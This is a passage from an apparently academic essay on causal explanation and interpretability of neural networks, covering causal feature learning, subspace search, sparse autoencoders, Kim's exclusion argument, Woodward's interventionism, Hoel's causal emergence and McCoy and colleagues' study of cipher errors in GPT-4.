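The El Niño study used 13,140 pairs of wind and sea-temperature maps of the Pacific. The method grouped temperature maps by their relation to the winds, and two of its four classes largely matched El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Ordinary clustering, which groups maps that look alike, did not separate El Niño from La Niña as well with four groups. The data were observational, so the result does not establish that the classes are causal.

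### From images to hidden layers

Researchers can skip most of this procedure in a neural network because they can set a layer to any state. If every path from input to output passes through the layer, there is also no confounding, so the output is the same whether the input produces a given state of the whole layer or researchers set the layer to that state.

Confounding occurs again when we consider only part of a layer. In the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, suppose the four inputs are equally frequent and we look at h1 alone.

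| h1 | y when we observe this value | y when we set this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 on three inputs, −2 on one |
| 1 | 1 | 1 on three inputs, −1 on one |
| 2 | 0 | 2 on three inputs, 0 on one |

The values h1 = 0 and h1 = 2 are in the same observational class but have different effects, so this is one of the exceptions to the theorem. If the weight on h2 were −1.9 instead of −2, y would be 0.1 when we observe h1 = 2, and observation would separate the two values. Randomly chosen weights would be very unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. But training pushes a network towards it whenever two different internal states should lead to the same answer, so the theorem is unreliable for trained networks.

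### The output under another name

If we treat the whole hidden layer as the cause, then for the three hidden states that occur, the macro-variable is the proportionate cause described earlier. Its values are {(0,0), (2,1)}, for an even number of active inputs, and {(1,0)}, for an odd number.

If we allow every pair of values that a researcher could impose on h1 and h2, two states belong to the same class exactly when they have the same value of h1 − 2·h2. The classes are the parallel lines h1 − 2·h2 = c.

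| c | Some states on the line | y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1,1), (3,2) | −1 |
| 0 | (0,0), (2,1), (4,2) | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0), (3,1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2,0), (4,1) | 2 |

The macro-variable c always equals y, as it would in any deterministic network. If the rest of the network computes y = g(h) from the layer's state h, two states have the same effect if and only if g gives them the same value. The classes therefore match the values of y one to one, so for a single effect, the coarsest variable at a layer is a relabeling of the output.

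The same argument applies at every layer, including the input. Grouping the four inputs by their effect on y also gives "even" and "odd". The method would therefore find the answer in the input, before the network had computed anything.

Chalupka and colleagues' definition has this feature too, since it identifies each value of the visual cause with a probability distribution over the response. We still learn something from the bars example because we can describe one of the classes independently of the response, as the images with a complete row of black pixels. In the two-unit network, the description h1 − 2·h2 only repeats the output weights.

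Making the classes coarser does not help. Huang and colleagues extend the method to continuous effects by dividing them into intervals. In our network, this turns the lines into strips, but each strip is still a range of y. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the original method separates causes that differ only trivially and merges effects whose differences matter. In their example of smoking and age at death, it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because the two are equally probable whatever a person smokes. They propose grouping causes by whether they are the best choice for a particular person. This fits some practical decisions better, but the resulting variable has only the values "best" and "not best", so it renames the person's goal instead of the output.

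### Asking for more than one effect

One way to avoid merely renaming the output is to require the variable to account for several effects. Let p = h1 − 2·h2, and suppose the network has two outputs, max(0, p) and max(0, −p). The coarsest variable that determines both is p, although neither output determines p by itself. A single number is enough here, but it might not have been. If we added a third output, h1 + h2, we would need the full hidden state, because no two hidden states would produce the same three outputs.

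We can also look for intermediate steps if we group inputs by the hidden state they produce. In the two-unit network, (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden state, and the other two inputs each produce their own. The macro-variable is now the number of active inputs. The network computes this number first, then outputs whether it is odd.

A third option is to state in advance what property of the input the variable tracks, and what should happen if we change the variable while others stay the same. In the indirect-object task, the order of the names is distinct from the output, because the same order leads to "Mary" in one sentence and "Juana" in another.

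### What three methods assume

Researchers usually obtain variables from a network's activations in one of the following ways.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Main assumption | What would count against a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace search | A hypothesised algorithm with named variables | The network encodes each variable in a simple form, usually a linear one | Swapping the subspace between runs does not change the output as the algorithm predicts |
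| Sparse dictionary | A large collection of activations | Each activation is a sum of a few directions that overlap little | New training runs find different directions, or editing a feature lacks the expected effect |
| Causal representation learning | Data in which the underlying concepts vary in suitable ways | The concepts vary separately enough to tell them apart | A learned variable changes when only a different concept does |

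### Searching for a hypothesised variable

Distributed alignment search is a subspace search that Makelov's and Wu's groups disagreed over. It tests a hypothesised variable by transforming a layer's activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates between two runs, and transforming the result back.

The original method allows only linear transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then recover the inputs to the two runs and map the swapped state to an activation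 that gives the required answer. The two-unit network does not meet this condition because inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden state, so no transformation could find a variable for x1 there. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting this condition.

They also showed that such transformations can be learned in practice. On the indirect-object task, they searched the Pythia language models for a variable recording the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, swaps gave the predicted answer on 100 per cent of held-out examples, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear transformations came close to this score only in fully trained models.

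This result supports the linear method in one respect, because the method's success depended on what the model had learned. But if a linear search fails, the network may lack the variable or may encode it non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a non-linear transformation by swapping values between prompts with and without a property. A successful swap is weak evidence unless the same search fails on an untrained network.

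A better compromise may be to specify the form of the encoding in advance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions features that correspond to an angle on a circle or a magnitude instead of a position along a line. If the network that adds modulo 4 encodes a number as an angle, rotating that encoding by a quarter-turn should raise the answer by 1. A researcher who fixes this rule beforehand cannot adjust it to fit the network's behavior.

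### Sparse dictionaries

Learning a sparse dictionary, for example with a sparse autoencoder, requires no hypothesis about what the features represent. This makes it useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of, but raises the question of identifiability, whether the evidence could determine a single answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define identifiability relative to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers usually treat dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and scale of their features.

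According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the classical guarantees for sparse dictionaries require directions that overlap little, and language models probably violate this condition. When directions overlap heavily, different small sets of features can produce the same activation. In the earlier example, w alone produced the same activation as u and w − u together. An accurate reconstruction doesn't show which set is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the true one only on artificial data for which the true one is known.

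Researchers can check whether training twice gives the same dictionary, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends. If it doesn't, the method can't be reliably recovering a true set of features. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are the right ones. With feature splitting, every run could find separate directions for cats and dogs, even though the later component responds only to the broader category of pets.

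Even a correct direction needs a causal test. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats a perfect match between learned and true directions as only correlational evidence, and also ablates and steers each feature. In one check, the learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true one. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, the network's final step clipped it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. A researcher could easily have concluded from this result that the feature had no causal effect.

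Researchers can also adapt the network to the dictionary by training a language model and its autoencoder together while keeping the directions at right angles, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a bound on the unintended effects of editing a feature when the directions are nearly at right angles, which explains why this helps with interventions. The resulting features are easier to identify and edit, but they belong to the retrained network and may not explain the original one.

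### Learning from controlled variation

In causal representation learning, researchers assume that underlying variables generated the data and study what evidence would let them recover those variables. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that recovery is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The usual remedy is to use data in which the variables change in different ways, ideally because someone has intervened on them.

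Sparse shift autoencoders apply this to language models. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unlabeled concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Suppose sentiment moves the activation along u and topic moves it along w. If both always rise by 1, every pair differs by u + w, so u and w can't be recovered individually from the data.

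A researcher could expose the mistake by checking whether the supposed sentiment variable changes between texts that differ only in topic. As with probes, showing that the network uses sentiment would require an intervention.

Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and the other is not. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the hidden states (0,0) and (2,1) both produce an output of 0, but setting h2 to 0 leaves the output at 0 in the first case and raises it to 2 in the second.

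## Whether higher-level causes compete with lower-level ones

Suppose a researcher finds a coarse variable inside a language model and concludes that the model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" because it represented the subject as plural. A sceptic could reply that the activations and weights were already enough to produce "are", which left nothing for the representation to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised the same difficulty in his exclusion argument against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them.

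### Kim's exclusion argument

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's *The “Supervenience Argument”* sets out the premises of Kim's 2005 version of the argument. To adapt the argument to a network, let M be the model's representation of the subject as plural, and let P be the exact state of the layer containing that representation.

1. M supervenes on the layer's state, and P guarantees M.
2. M is not identical to P, because other states of the layer would also represent the subject as plural.
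3. Given the weights, P is a sufficient cause of the output "are".
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined.
5. M and P do not overdetermine the output, because overdetermining causes must be able to occur separately, and P cannot occur without M.
6. Therefore M does not cause the output.

Philosophers support premise 3 for minds by arguing that physics is causally complete, but in a network anyone can check it by restarting the calculation from that layer.

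Premises 4 and 5 are less secure. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri remark that both sound like tautologies, but they do so on different readings of "overdetermined." If the word means having several sufficient causes, premise 4 is trivially true, and premise 5 assumes that M is not one of them. If it means having several *independent* sufficient causes, premise 5 is trivially true, but premise 4 assumes the disputed point, that an event cannot have two sufficient causes that depend on each other.

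Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object most strongly to Kim's unstated assumption that if two properties differ, their instances on a particular occasion are different events. They think a non-reductive physicalist has no reason to grant this. If the model's representing the subject as plural and the layer's being in state P were a single event, there would be only one cause, and so no competition.

The argument also proves more than the sceptic wants because, as they note, it applies to any supervening property, not only mental ones. A network's activations supervene on the voltages in a chip, and a different chip could produce the same activations with different voltages. By the same reasoning, the activations would cause nothing, since the voltages would already cause all of their supposed effects. So anyone who accepts that patching an activation can reveal a cause must reject one of the argument's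 premises.

### Why a supervening variable resists intervention

Interventionism seemed to give non-reductive physicalists a way to show that mental states are causes. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober proposed changing a mental state while holding fixed any causes it shares with its supposed effect. If the effect changes, the mental state is a cause of it. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, replied that Woodward's 2003 definitions make this test impossible.

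The two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, shows why. Let E be whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. The hidden state (1,0) means odd, while (0,0) and (2,1) mean even. We can't change E from odd to even without changing h1, which also affects y by a route that does not pass through E. But Woodward required an intervention on E to affect y only through E, and to be independent of every cause of y that acts by another route. No change to E can meet these conditions, so E has no interventions and does not count as a cause of y, even though y is 1 exactly when E is odd.

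This argument has weaker premises than Kim's. It requires only that P have some influence on the effect, not that P be sufficient for it, and it does not require ruling out overdetermination. Baumgartner describes a neuron that makes two others fire, each of which is enough to make a fourth fire. Woodward's theory counts both middle neurons as causes because an experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed, which is impossible with E and the hidden state.

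Leaving h1 and h2 out of the model and keeping only E and y doesn't satisfy Woodward's original conditions, which refer to *every* other cause of y, whether or not it is in the model. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) does give a reason to keep E in a separate model from h1 and h2. It requires that we be able to set the variables in a causal model to any combination of their values, and we can't make E odd while the hidden state is (0,0).

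Relaxing the conditions to cover only the variables in the model would be worse. In the earlier example, an experimenter sets a barometer to match the air pressure. If the model left out air pressure, setting the needle would count as an intervention, and the barometer would count as a cause of the storm.

### Woodward's amended definition

Woodward responded by changing what an experimenter has to hold fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a preprint of an article he published in 2015, argues that the standard exclusion arguments make a mistake about this. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, reconstructs the new definition. An intervention on X must still cause X and override its other causes, but two requirements are looser:

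- The intervention may affect Y through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition. It must be independent of all causes of Y that lie on neither kind of route.
- X is a direct cause of Y if some such intervention changes Y while we hold the other variables fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

The table applies this to E.

| Change to the hidden state | Effect on E | Effect on y |
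|---|---|---|
| (1,0) to (0,0) | Odd to even | 1 to 0 |
| (1,0) to (2,1) | Odd to even | 1 to 0 |
| (0,0) to (2,1) | None | None |
| (1,0) to (2,0), which no input produces | Odd to even, if we judge by h1 | 1 to 2 |

E is now a direct cause of y, because changing E changes y and we no longer have to hold h1 and h2 fixed. One such change is enough to show this, so the odd result in the last row doesn't affect the conclusion.

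Woodward defends the exemption by analogy. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease by trying to change the total while holding both HDL and LDL fixed. Similarly, researchers testing a drug don't try to give it to patients while holding its chemical composition fixed.

However, the exemption from holding lower-level variables fixed should cover only the smallest set of activations that determines the variable we are testing. Otherwise it would permit ordinary fat-handed interventions, which also affect the output through other variables. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, for example, the first of the three hidden neurons is disconnected from the output. Its value still supervenes on the state of the whole layer, since it can't change unless the layer does. If we let the whole layer vary, changing it from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5) changes the output from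 1 to 5, and the disconnected neuron looks like a cause. If we exempt only the first neuron and hold the third at 1, the output stays at 1.

### Whether the amendment assumes what it should prove

An epiphenomenalist believes that mental states are by-products of brain states and have no effects of their own. Baumgartner argues that the amended definition begs the question against this view. One causal graph of the two-unit network has arrows to y from h1 and h2 only, and another adds an arrow from E to y. An experimenter could tell them apart only by changing E while holding the hidden state fixed, which is impossible. Yet under the amended definition, the graph with the extra arrow is always the correct one.

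Woodward answers that causal structures differ only if interventions would have different results, so the two graphs depict the same causal structure. Baumgartner replies that the extra arrow is then only a convention for drawing graphs, and that we could equally well draw as few arrows as possible, which would favour the epiphenomenalist.

He also thinks the analogies fail. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its components, so it has no separate influence that could confuse the experiment. But many non-reductive physicalists believe that mental properties have causal powers beyond those of their physical bases. If so, we would normally want to hold the base fixed to see which was responsible. Even on the amended definition, this extra influence would reach only one step. In a network, changing M makes no difference to anything later once we hold the next layer fixed.

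Baumgartner seems right that no experiment could show that a supervening variable has causal power beyond that of its base. But by his own distinction, most claims about neural networks avoid this problem. E is only a way of grouping hidden states, as total cholesterol is only a sum. E has no second route to y that could confound a test, and nobody who studies the network needs to claim that it does. The charge of begging the question applies to philosophers who hoped to refute epiphenomenalism by experiment. Weslake thinks the best version of interventionism implies that Kim's exclusion principle is false, but that working out why exposes a weakness in the theory.

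A more useful reply draws on conditional irrelevance, which means that the details no longer matter to y once E is fixed. Experiments can't decide between the two graphs, but they can test for conditional irrelevance, and it holds for the states that inputs produce. It doesn't hold for total cholesterol, because the components still matter to heart disease once the total is fixed. The amended definition counts both E and total cholesterol as causes, so it can't capture this difference by itself.

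On Woodward's deflationary view, talk of levels is only a way of stating local claims about conditional independence, so E and the hidden state do not compete as causes of y. The claim that E causes y summarises how y depends on h1 and h2. This summary omits nothing that matters to y, because h1 and h2 are conditionally irrelevant to y given E. E adds no further cause to the hidden state, as an epiphenomenalist would point out, but the claim that E causes y can still be true and informative.

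### Effective information

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a higher level can have *more* causal influence than the level beneath it. Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed this theory, known as causal emergence, in 2013. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) motivates it with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions of the air molecules are enough to predict the reading, but unlike the room's temperature, they are not necessary for it, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

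The theory measures causal influence by effective information (EI). To calculate it, we set a cause C to each of its possible values equally often and find how many bits of uncertainty about the effect this removes, which is their mutual information I:

EI = I(C; effect), with C set uniformly at random.

A system shows causal emergence if some coarse description of it has a higher EI than the detailed one.

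Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. If we set the four input combinations equally often, the output is 1 a quarter of the time. The gate is deterministic, so the EI is just the entropy of the output:

EI = ¼·log₂ 4 + ¾·log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we group the inputs into "both on" and "not both on" and set these two classes equally often, half the outputs are 1, and the effective information (EI) is 1 bit. The coarse description therefore has 0.19 bits more EI than the description with ungrouped inputs.

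The gain comes from how often we set each value.

| What we set | Share of trials with both inputs on | Information about the output |
|---|---|---|
| Four combinations, equally often | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two classes, equally often | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Four combinations, "both on" half the time and the others one-sixth each | 1/2 | 1 bit |

When the detailed combinations get the same weights as the classes, they carry just as much information, so merging them adds none. This also holds for noisy systems, as Gebharter and Eronen's result about specificity implies. They avoid the apparent gain from merging by weighting a cause's values by how often they actually occur in the system, so the coarse variable's frequencies follow from the detailed variable's.

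Hoel acknowledges that critics have objected to the uniform weighting. In one of his two replies, he argues that the weights should differ between levels, because an experimenter chooses interventions on a coarse variable without regard to what it is made of. Someone testing a light switch flips it up and down without weighting the two positions by the number of atoms involved. This is a reasonable description of experiments, but it doesn't justify crediting the difference in EI to the system. Two experiments that describe a gate in equal detail will still give different results if one turns both inputs on twice as often as the other.

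His other reply is a new measure, which he says finds emergence whatever weights we use.

### Hoel's 2025 revision

The revised theory scores a description by two properties. Determinism is 1 when each state leads to a single next state. Specificity is 1 when the effects are spread evenly over all the states, as they are if every state has an effect of its own. (Gebharter and Eronen use the same word for a different measure.) One version of the score is

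determinism + specificity − 1,

which equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states in the description. Causal emergence is the rise in this score as we merge states.

One example has eight states in two groups of four, where each state moves at random to any member of its own group. The EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the original theory finds no emergence. The new score divides EI by its maximum, which is 3 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the groups, so the eight states score 1/3 and the groups score 1. Hoel regards this as a case of emergence that the original theory missed.

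A deterministic system with four states can test whether the new score resolves the critics' objections. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. The coarse description merges the first three states.

| Weights | Score for four states | Score for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at each level | 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Same at both levels (1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |

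Hoel is right that the gain survives when the weights match. But both descriptions in the second row carry exactly 1 bit, and the score doubles only because the coarse description has fewer states and therefore a lower maximum. The emergence in this example still comes from the measure.

The case for the coarse description is stronger if the system is noisy. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 instead move at random among themselves. The scores are the same as in the table, but they now reflect a real feature of the system, since we can predict the next group with certainty but the next state only with probability 1/3. Even so, someone who knows the exact state can predict the next group just as well as someone who knows only the current group. The coarse description is more reliable because it makes a less detailed prediction.

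A neural network with fixed weights has no such noise. Hoel says that emergence vanishes only if a system has neither noise nor different states that lead to the same effect. Classifiers necessarily have such states, because they map many inputs to a few outputs, so finding emergence in one would be unsurprising. In the AND gate, the classes "both on" and "not both on" just rename the two outputs. Causal feature learning had the same problem when there was a single effect.

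The revision also treats exclusion differently. The 2013 theory picked out the one level with the highest EI, so a higher level could exclude a lower one, reversing Kim's argument. Hoel now finds this counterintuitive. In the new theory, we merge states one step at a time and credit each level with the amount by which it raises the score, so the levels share the total instead of competing for it. In one example, a system with eight states starts at 0.66 and reaches 1 once four equivalent states have merged, after which further merging adds nothing. But Hoel grants that the higher levels may be fully reducible to the lowest one, so an epiphenomenalist can accept the numbers and deny that they measure causal power.

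### Effective information in artificial networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel applied effective information to artificial networks in 2020. They fed random noise into a layer and measured the mutual information between its input and output. They tracked this quantity during training, separating how sensitively the layer's connections passed on the noise from how much overlapping connections interfered with it. The results describe how strongly one layer influences the next, but a high value does not show that a coarse description of the layer is better than a detailed one.

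Researchers also use neural networks to find emergence in other systems. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish this use of machine learning from the use of causal emergence to improve machine learning.

Looking for emergence inside a large network presents two practical obstacles. The first is the number of ways to group the network's states. Eight states allow 4,140 groupings, and ten on-off units already have 1,024 states. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, notes that Hoel's original theory requires researchers to choose a grouping in advance. The second obstacle is that many activations have no upper limit, so there is no uniform distribution over all their values. Researchers have to choose a range, and the result depends on it.

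The review also describes an alternative by Rosas and colleagues that needs no grouping, because it looks for features that predict the future better than the individual parts do. Hoel objects that such measures depend on the data. In a ring of gates that each copy the previous one, the mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are, even though each gate always completely controls the next. In a language model, the amount of emergence would therefore vary with the choice of prompts.

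### What a feature competes with

The exclusion dispute does settle that researchers testing whether a feature affects the output should not freeze the activations that make up the feature. They do have to rule out effects from other activations that change at the same time. They don't need to show that the feature has an influence beyond that of its activations, or that it scores higher on some measure of causal strength.

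Woodward's exemption does not settle whether a feature's content has any causal role. Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 of the two-unit network come from two smoke detectors, so that the hidden state (1,0) represents smoke in exactly one room. If someone connects the same inputs to two door sensors instead, (1,0) will represent exactly one open door, but it will still give y = 1. Content of this kind doesn't supervene on the layer, so the first premise of the exclusion argument is false of it. Yet changing the content while the activations stay fixed makes no difference to the output. The exemption doesn't help, because we can hold the activations fixed while the content changes.

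Two higher-level descriptions can compete with each other, and the exclusion argument does not help a researcher choose between them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model writes "are" because it represents the subject as plural. A serious rival is that it represents the most recent noun as plural. These two variables can compete because a researcher can change one without changing the other. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural and the most recent noun is singular. If the proposed feature changes when "keys" becomes "key" but not when "cabinet" becomes "cabinets", and if editing the feature changes the verb, the researcher has evidence for the subject hypothesis.

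## Explanations that do not cite internal causes

Researchers can explain what a network does without naming an internal cause, such as a feature that represents the subject of a verb as plural. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct decoding of one message was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth" for "Annathon" and "Prophetic" for "Copyright". The researchers had predicted errors of this kind, although they could not inspect GPT-4's activations. Their account would not be an explanation if every explanation of a network had to name internal causes.

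### What a network computes, and why

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. At the computational level, we ask what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, we ask what representations and steps it uses, and at the implementation level, how a physical system carries them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies this scheme to language models and places activation patching at the implementation level. It repeats Marr's cash register example. Shoppers expect the same total regardless of the order in which the cashier rings up their items, and expectations like this correspond to the rules of arithmetic, whatever the register is made of.

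We can treat the two-unit network the same way. Suppose its inputs are the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, and its output is the light. The light should be off when both switches are down, and flipping either switch should always change it. So the light must be on when one switch is up and off when both are. This is the only function that meets both requirements, and the network computes it.

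This explanation includes neither h1 nor h2, and it applies equally to a lookup table. But the fact that a function is right for a task doesn't by itself explain why a particular network computes it. Something, such as a designer or a training process, must have selected the network because it computes that function.

For language models, the training task is to predict the next word. McCoy and colleagues derive GPT-4's errors from this task. The model has to find the most probable output given the input, which by Bayes' rule is the output that maximises

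P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model decoded perfectly, only one output could have produced the coded message, and the second factor would make no difference. A model that decodes imperfectly gives some weight to other outputs. Suppose it gives the coded letters a probability of 0.9 if the right word produced them and 0.02 if a certain wrong word did. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, the right word scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the model writes the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave much as if it calculated these two factors, not that GPT-4 actually calculates them.

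### Why training produced the tendency

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions based on the task the models were trained on. Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task is deterministic. They should also do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker. The counting figures below come from Ku and colleagues, and the rest come from the original study.

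| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 (probable or improbable answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words (probable or improbable answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Count letters (answer 30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 (probable or improbable input) | 21% | 11% |

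This explanation is causal, but the cause is the text that shaped the network's weights, not anything inside the trained network. The corresponding what-if question is how the model would behave if its developers had trained it on different text.

The researchers did not retrain GPT-4, so their evidence is indirect. It is strongest for the effect of the answer's probability on accuracy. They took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. The cipher stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy must come from the sentences.

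The evidence about common tasks is weaker. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet, is about 60 times as common in Internet text as rot-2, which moves each letter two places, and both models tested decoded it much better. But because the alphabet has 26 letters, a model decoding rot-13 gets the right answer even if it moves the letters in the wrong direction. Similar gaps on other tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first or second letters of words, make it unlikely that this advantage explains the whole difference.

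Later models did better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher was 47 per cent for the least probable answers and 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, though a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that o3-mini, a later reasoning model, decoded 98.4 per cent of words across all 25 possible shifts, compared with about 80 per cent for GPT-4o. The test used only highly probable words, so this result bears on the frequency of the task and not on the probability of the answer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to what current models can do.

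McCoy and colleagues think the o1 results support their account, because OpenAI optimised the model for reasoning but probably also trained it to predict text. Their interpretation is reasonable, but almost any partial improvement would have fitted the account equally well. The comparison with GPT-4 is also fat-handed as a test of training, since o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and GPT-4 answered at once. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often they contain a given cipher. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) specifies the dependence on training data more exactly, deriving a model's errors from how often each candidate answer occurs with a given task in the training text. On this account, a model can give a frequent answer even when the prompt favours a rarer one.

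### Why no choice of weights would work

Suppose an engineer tries a hundred times to train a network with no hidden layer to control the staircase light. She uses different starting weights each time, and every attempt fails. We could trace each failure through the weights, but a short proof explains all of them.

Without a hidden layer, the network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and turns the light on if the result is above 0. The four inputs impose four conditions:

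- (0,0) must leave the light off, so b ≤ 0.
- (1,0) must turn it on, so w1 + b > 0.
- (0,1) must turn it on, so w2 + b > 0.
- (1,1) must leave it off, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first and last conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the middle two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

The philosopher Marc Lange holds that some explanations work by showing that the outcome had to happen, with a stronger necessity than causal laws have. In his best-known example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, and her method of handing them out doesn't matter.

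Woodward conceded in *Making Things Happen* that not every explanation is causal in his sense. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends mathematically on the number of dimensions of space-time, but this is not plausibly a claim about what would happen if someone intervened on that number. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward considers three ways to relax his theory. The first still requires an explanation to answer what-if questions, but the answers need not describe interventions. The second allows generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. The third drops the what-if requirement to allow explanations that show that something is irrelevant.

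The engineer's case fits the last two proposals. She can intervene on whether the network has a hidden layer, and the two-unit network shows that adding one makes success possible. She can also change the task so that the light must be on exactly when at least one switch is up, which a network without a hidden layer can do with w1 = w2 = 1 and b = −0.5. But nobody can change the link between the missing layer and the failure on the original task, because it is arithmetic. The proof also shows that the starting weights and the training method are irrelevant to that failure, which tracing a hundred failures could only suggest.

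*Explanation Beyond Causation?* (Reutlinger 2016) distinguishes three positions. Causal reductionists hold that apparently non-causal explanations are in fact causal. Pluralists accept both causal and non-causal explanations and give a separate theory of each, while monists look for one theory that covers both. *A Pluralist Account of Non-Causal Explanations in Science and Mathematics* (Saatsi) reviews Lange's book as a pluralist work. *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation* (Saatsi and Pexton 2013) is closer to monism. It argues that Woodward's account also covers some non-causal explanations of regularities, such as Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its mass. For explanations of regularities, it proposes keeping the account's what-if requirement and dropping the causal one.

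A reductionist can object that mathematical deductions often run in both directions while explanations do not. If a network of this general type controls the staircase light correctly, we can deduce that it has a hidden layer, but its success doesn't explain why it has one. In *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, Kostić and Pincock (2026) take up an objection of this sort, that no existing analysis of non-causal explanation respects the restrictions they call Asymmetry and Directionality. They defend two ways of answering it, one broadly ontic (based on what the world is like) and the other pragmatic.

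In the engineer's case, interventions determine the direction of explanation. Removing the hidden layer would stop the network from controlling the light, whereas changing a weight to spoil that control would leave the layer in place. This favours Woodward's account, because Lange's necessity alone doesn't distinguish the two directions. Interventions don't help with the orbits, where nobody can intervene on either side of the explanation.

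### Psychological causes without mechanisms

Other philosophers accept that computational explanations are causal but consider them incomplete. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that an analysis of a system's functions is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation as researchers fill in the mechanism's parts and what they do.

Michael Rescorla rejects this view of psychology. He argues that a psychological explanation is complete as a causal explanation if it correctly describes how a person's perception or behaviour would have differed had an intervention changed some psychological state, even if it doesn't describe the neurons involved. His main examples come from theories on which the visual system combines evidence from the eyes with prior assumptions. One such assumption is that light usually comes from above, which affects whether a shaded disc looks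 like a bump or a dent. In a 2004 experiment by Adams and colleagues, training shifted people's assumption about the direction of the light, and the shapes they saw changed accordingly.

The training also changed other mental states, for example by leading participants to believe that they had taken part in an experiment. Rescorla replies that, if the theory is right, such a belief can affect what they see only through the prior assumptions or the other elements of the theory, and those other elements stayed fixed. So the training still counts as an intervention on the assumption about light. This defence relies on the theory that the experiment is supposed to support, but most experiments on hidden variables do the same. Rescorla also accepts that some facts about the brain are explanatory, but denies that every explanation must include them. For example, stimulating cells in visual area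 V5 changes the motion a subject perceives, so those cells are difference-makers.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

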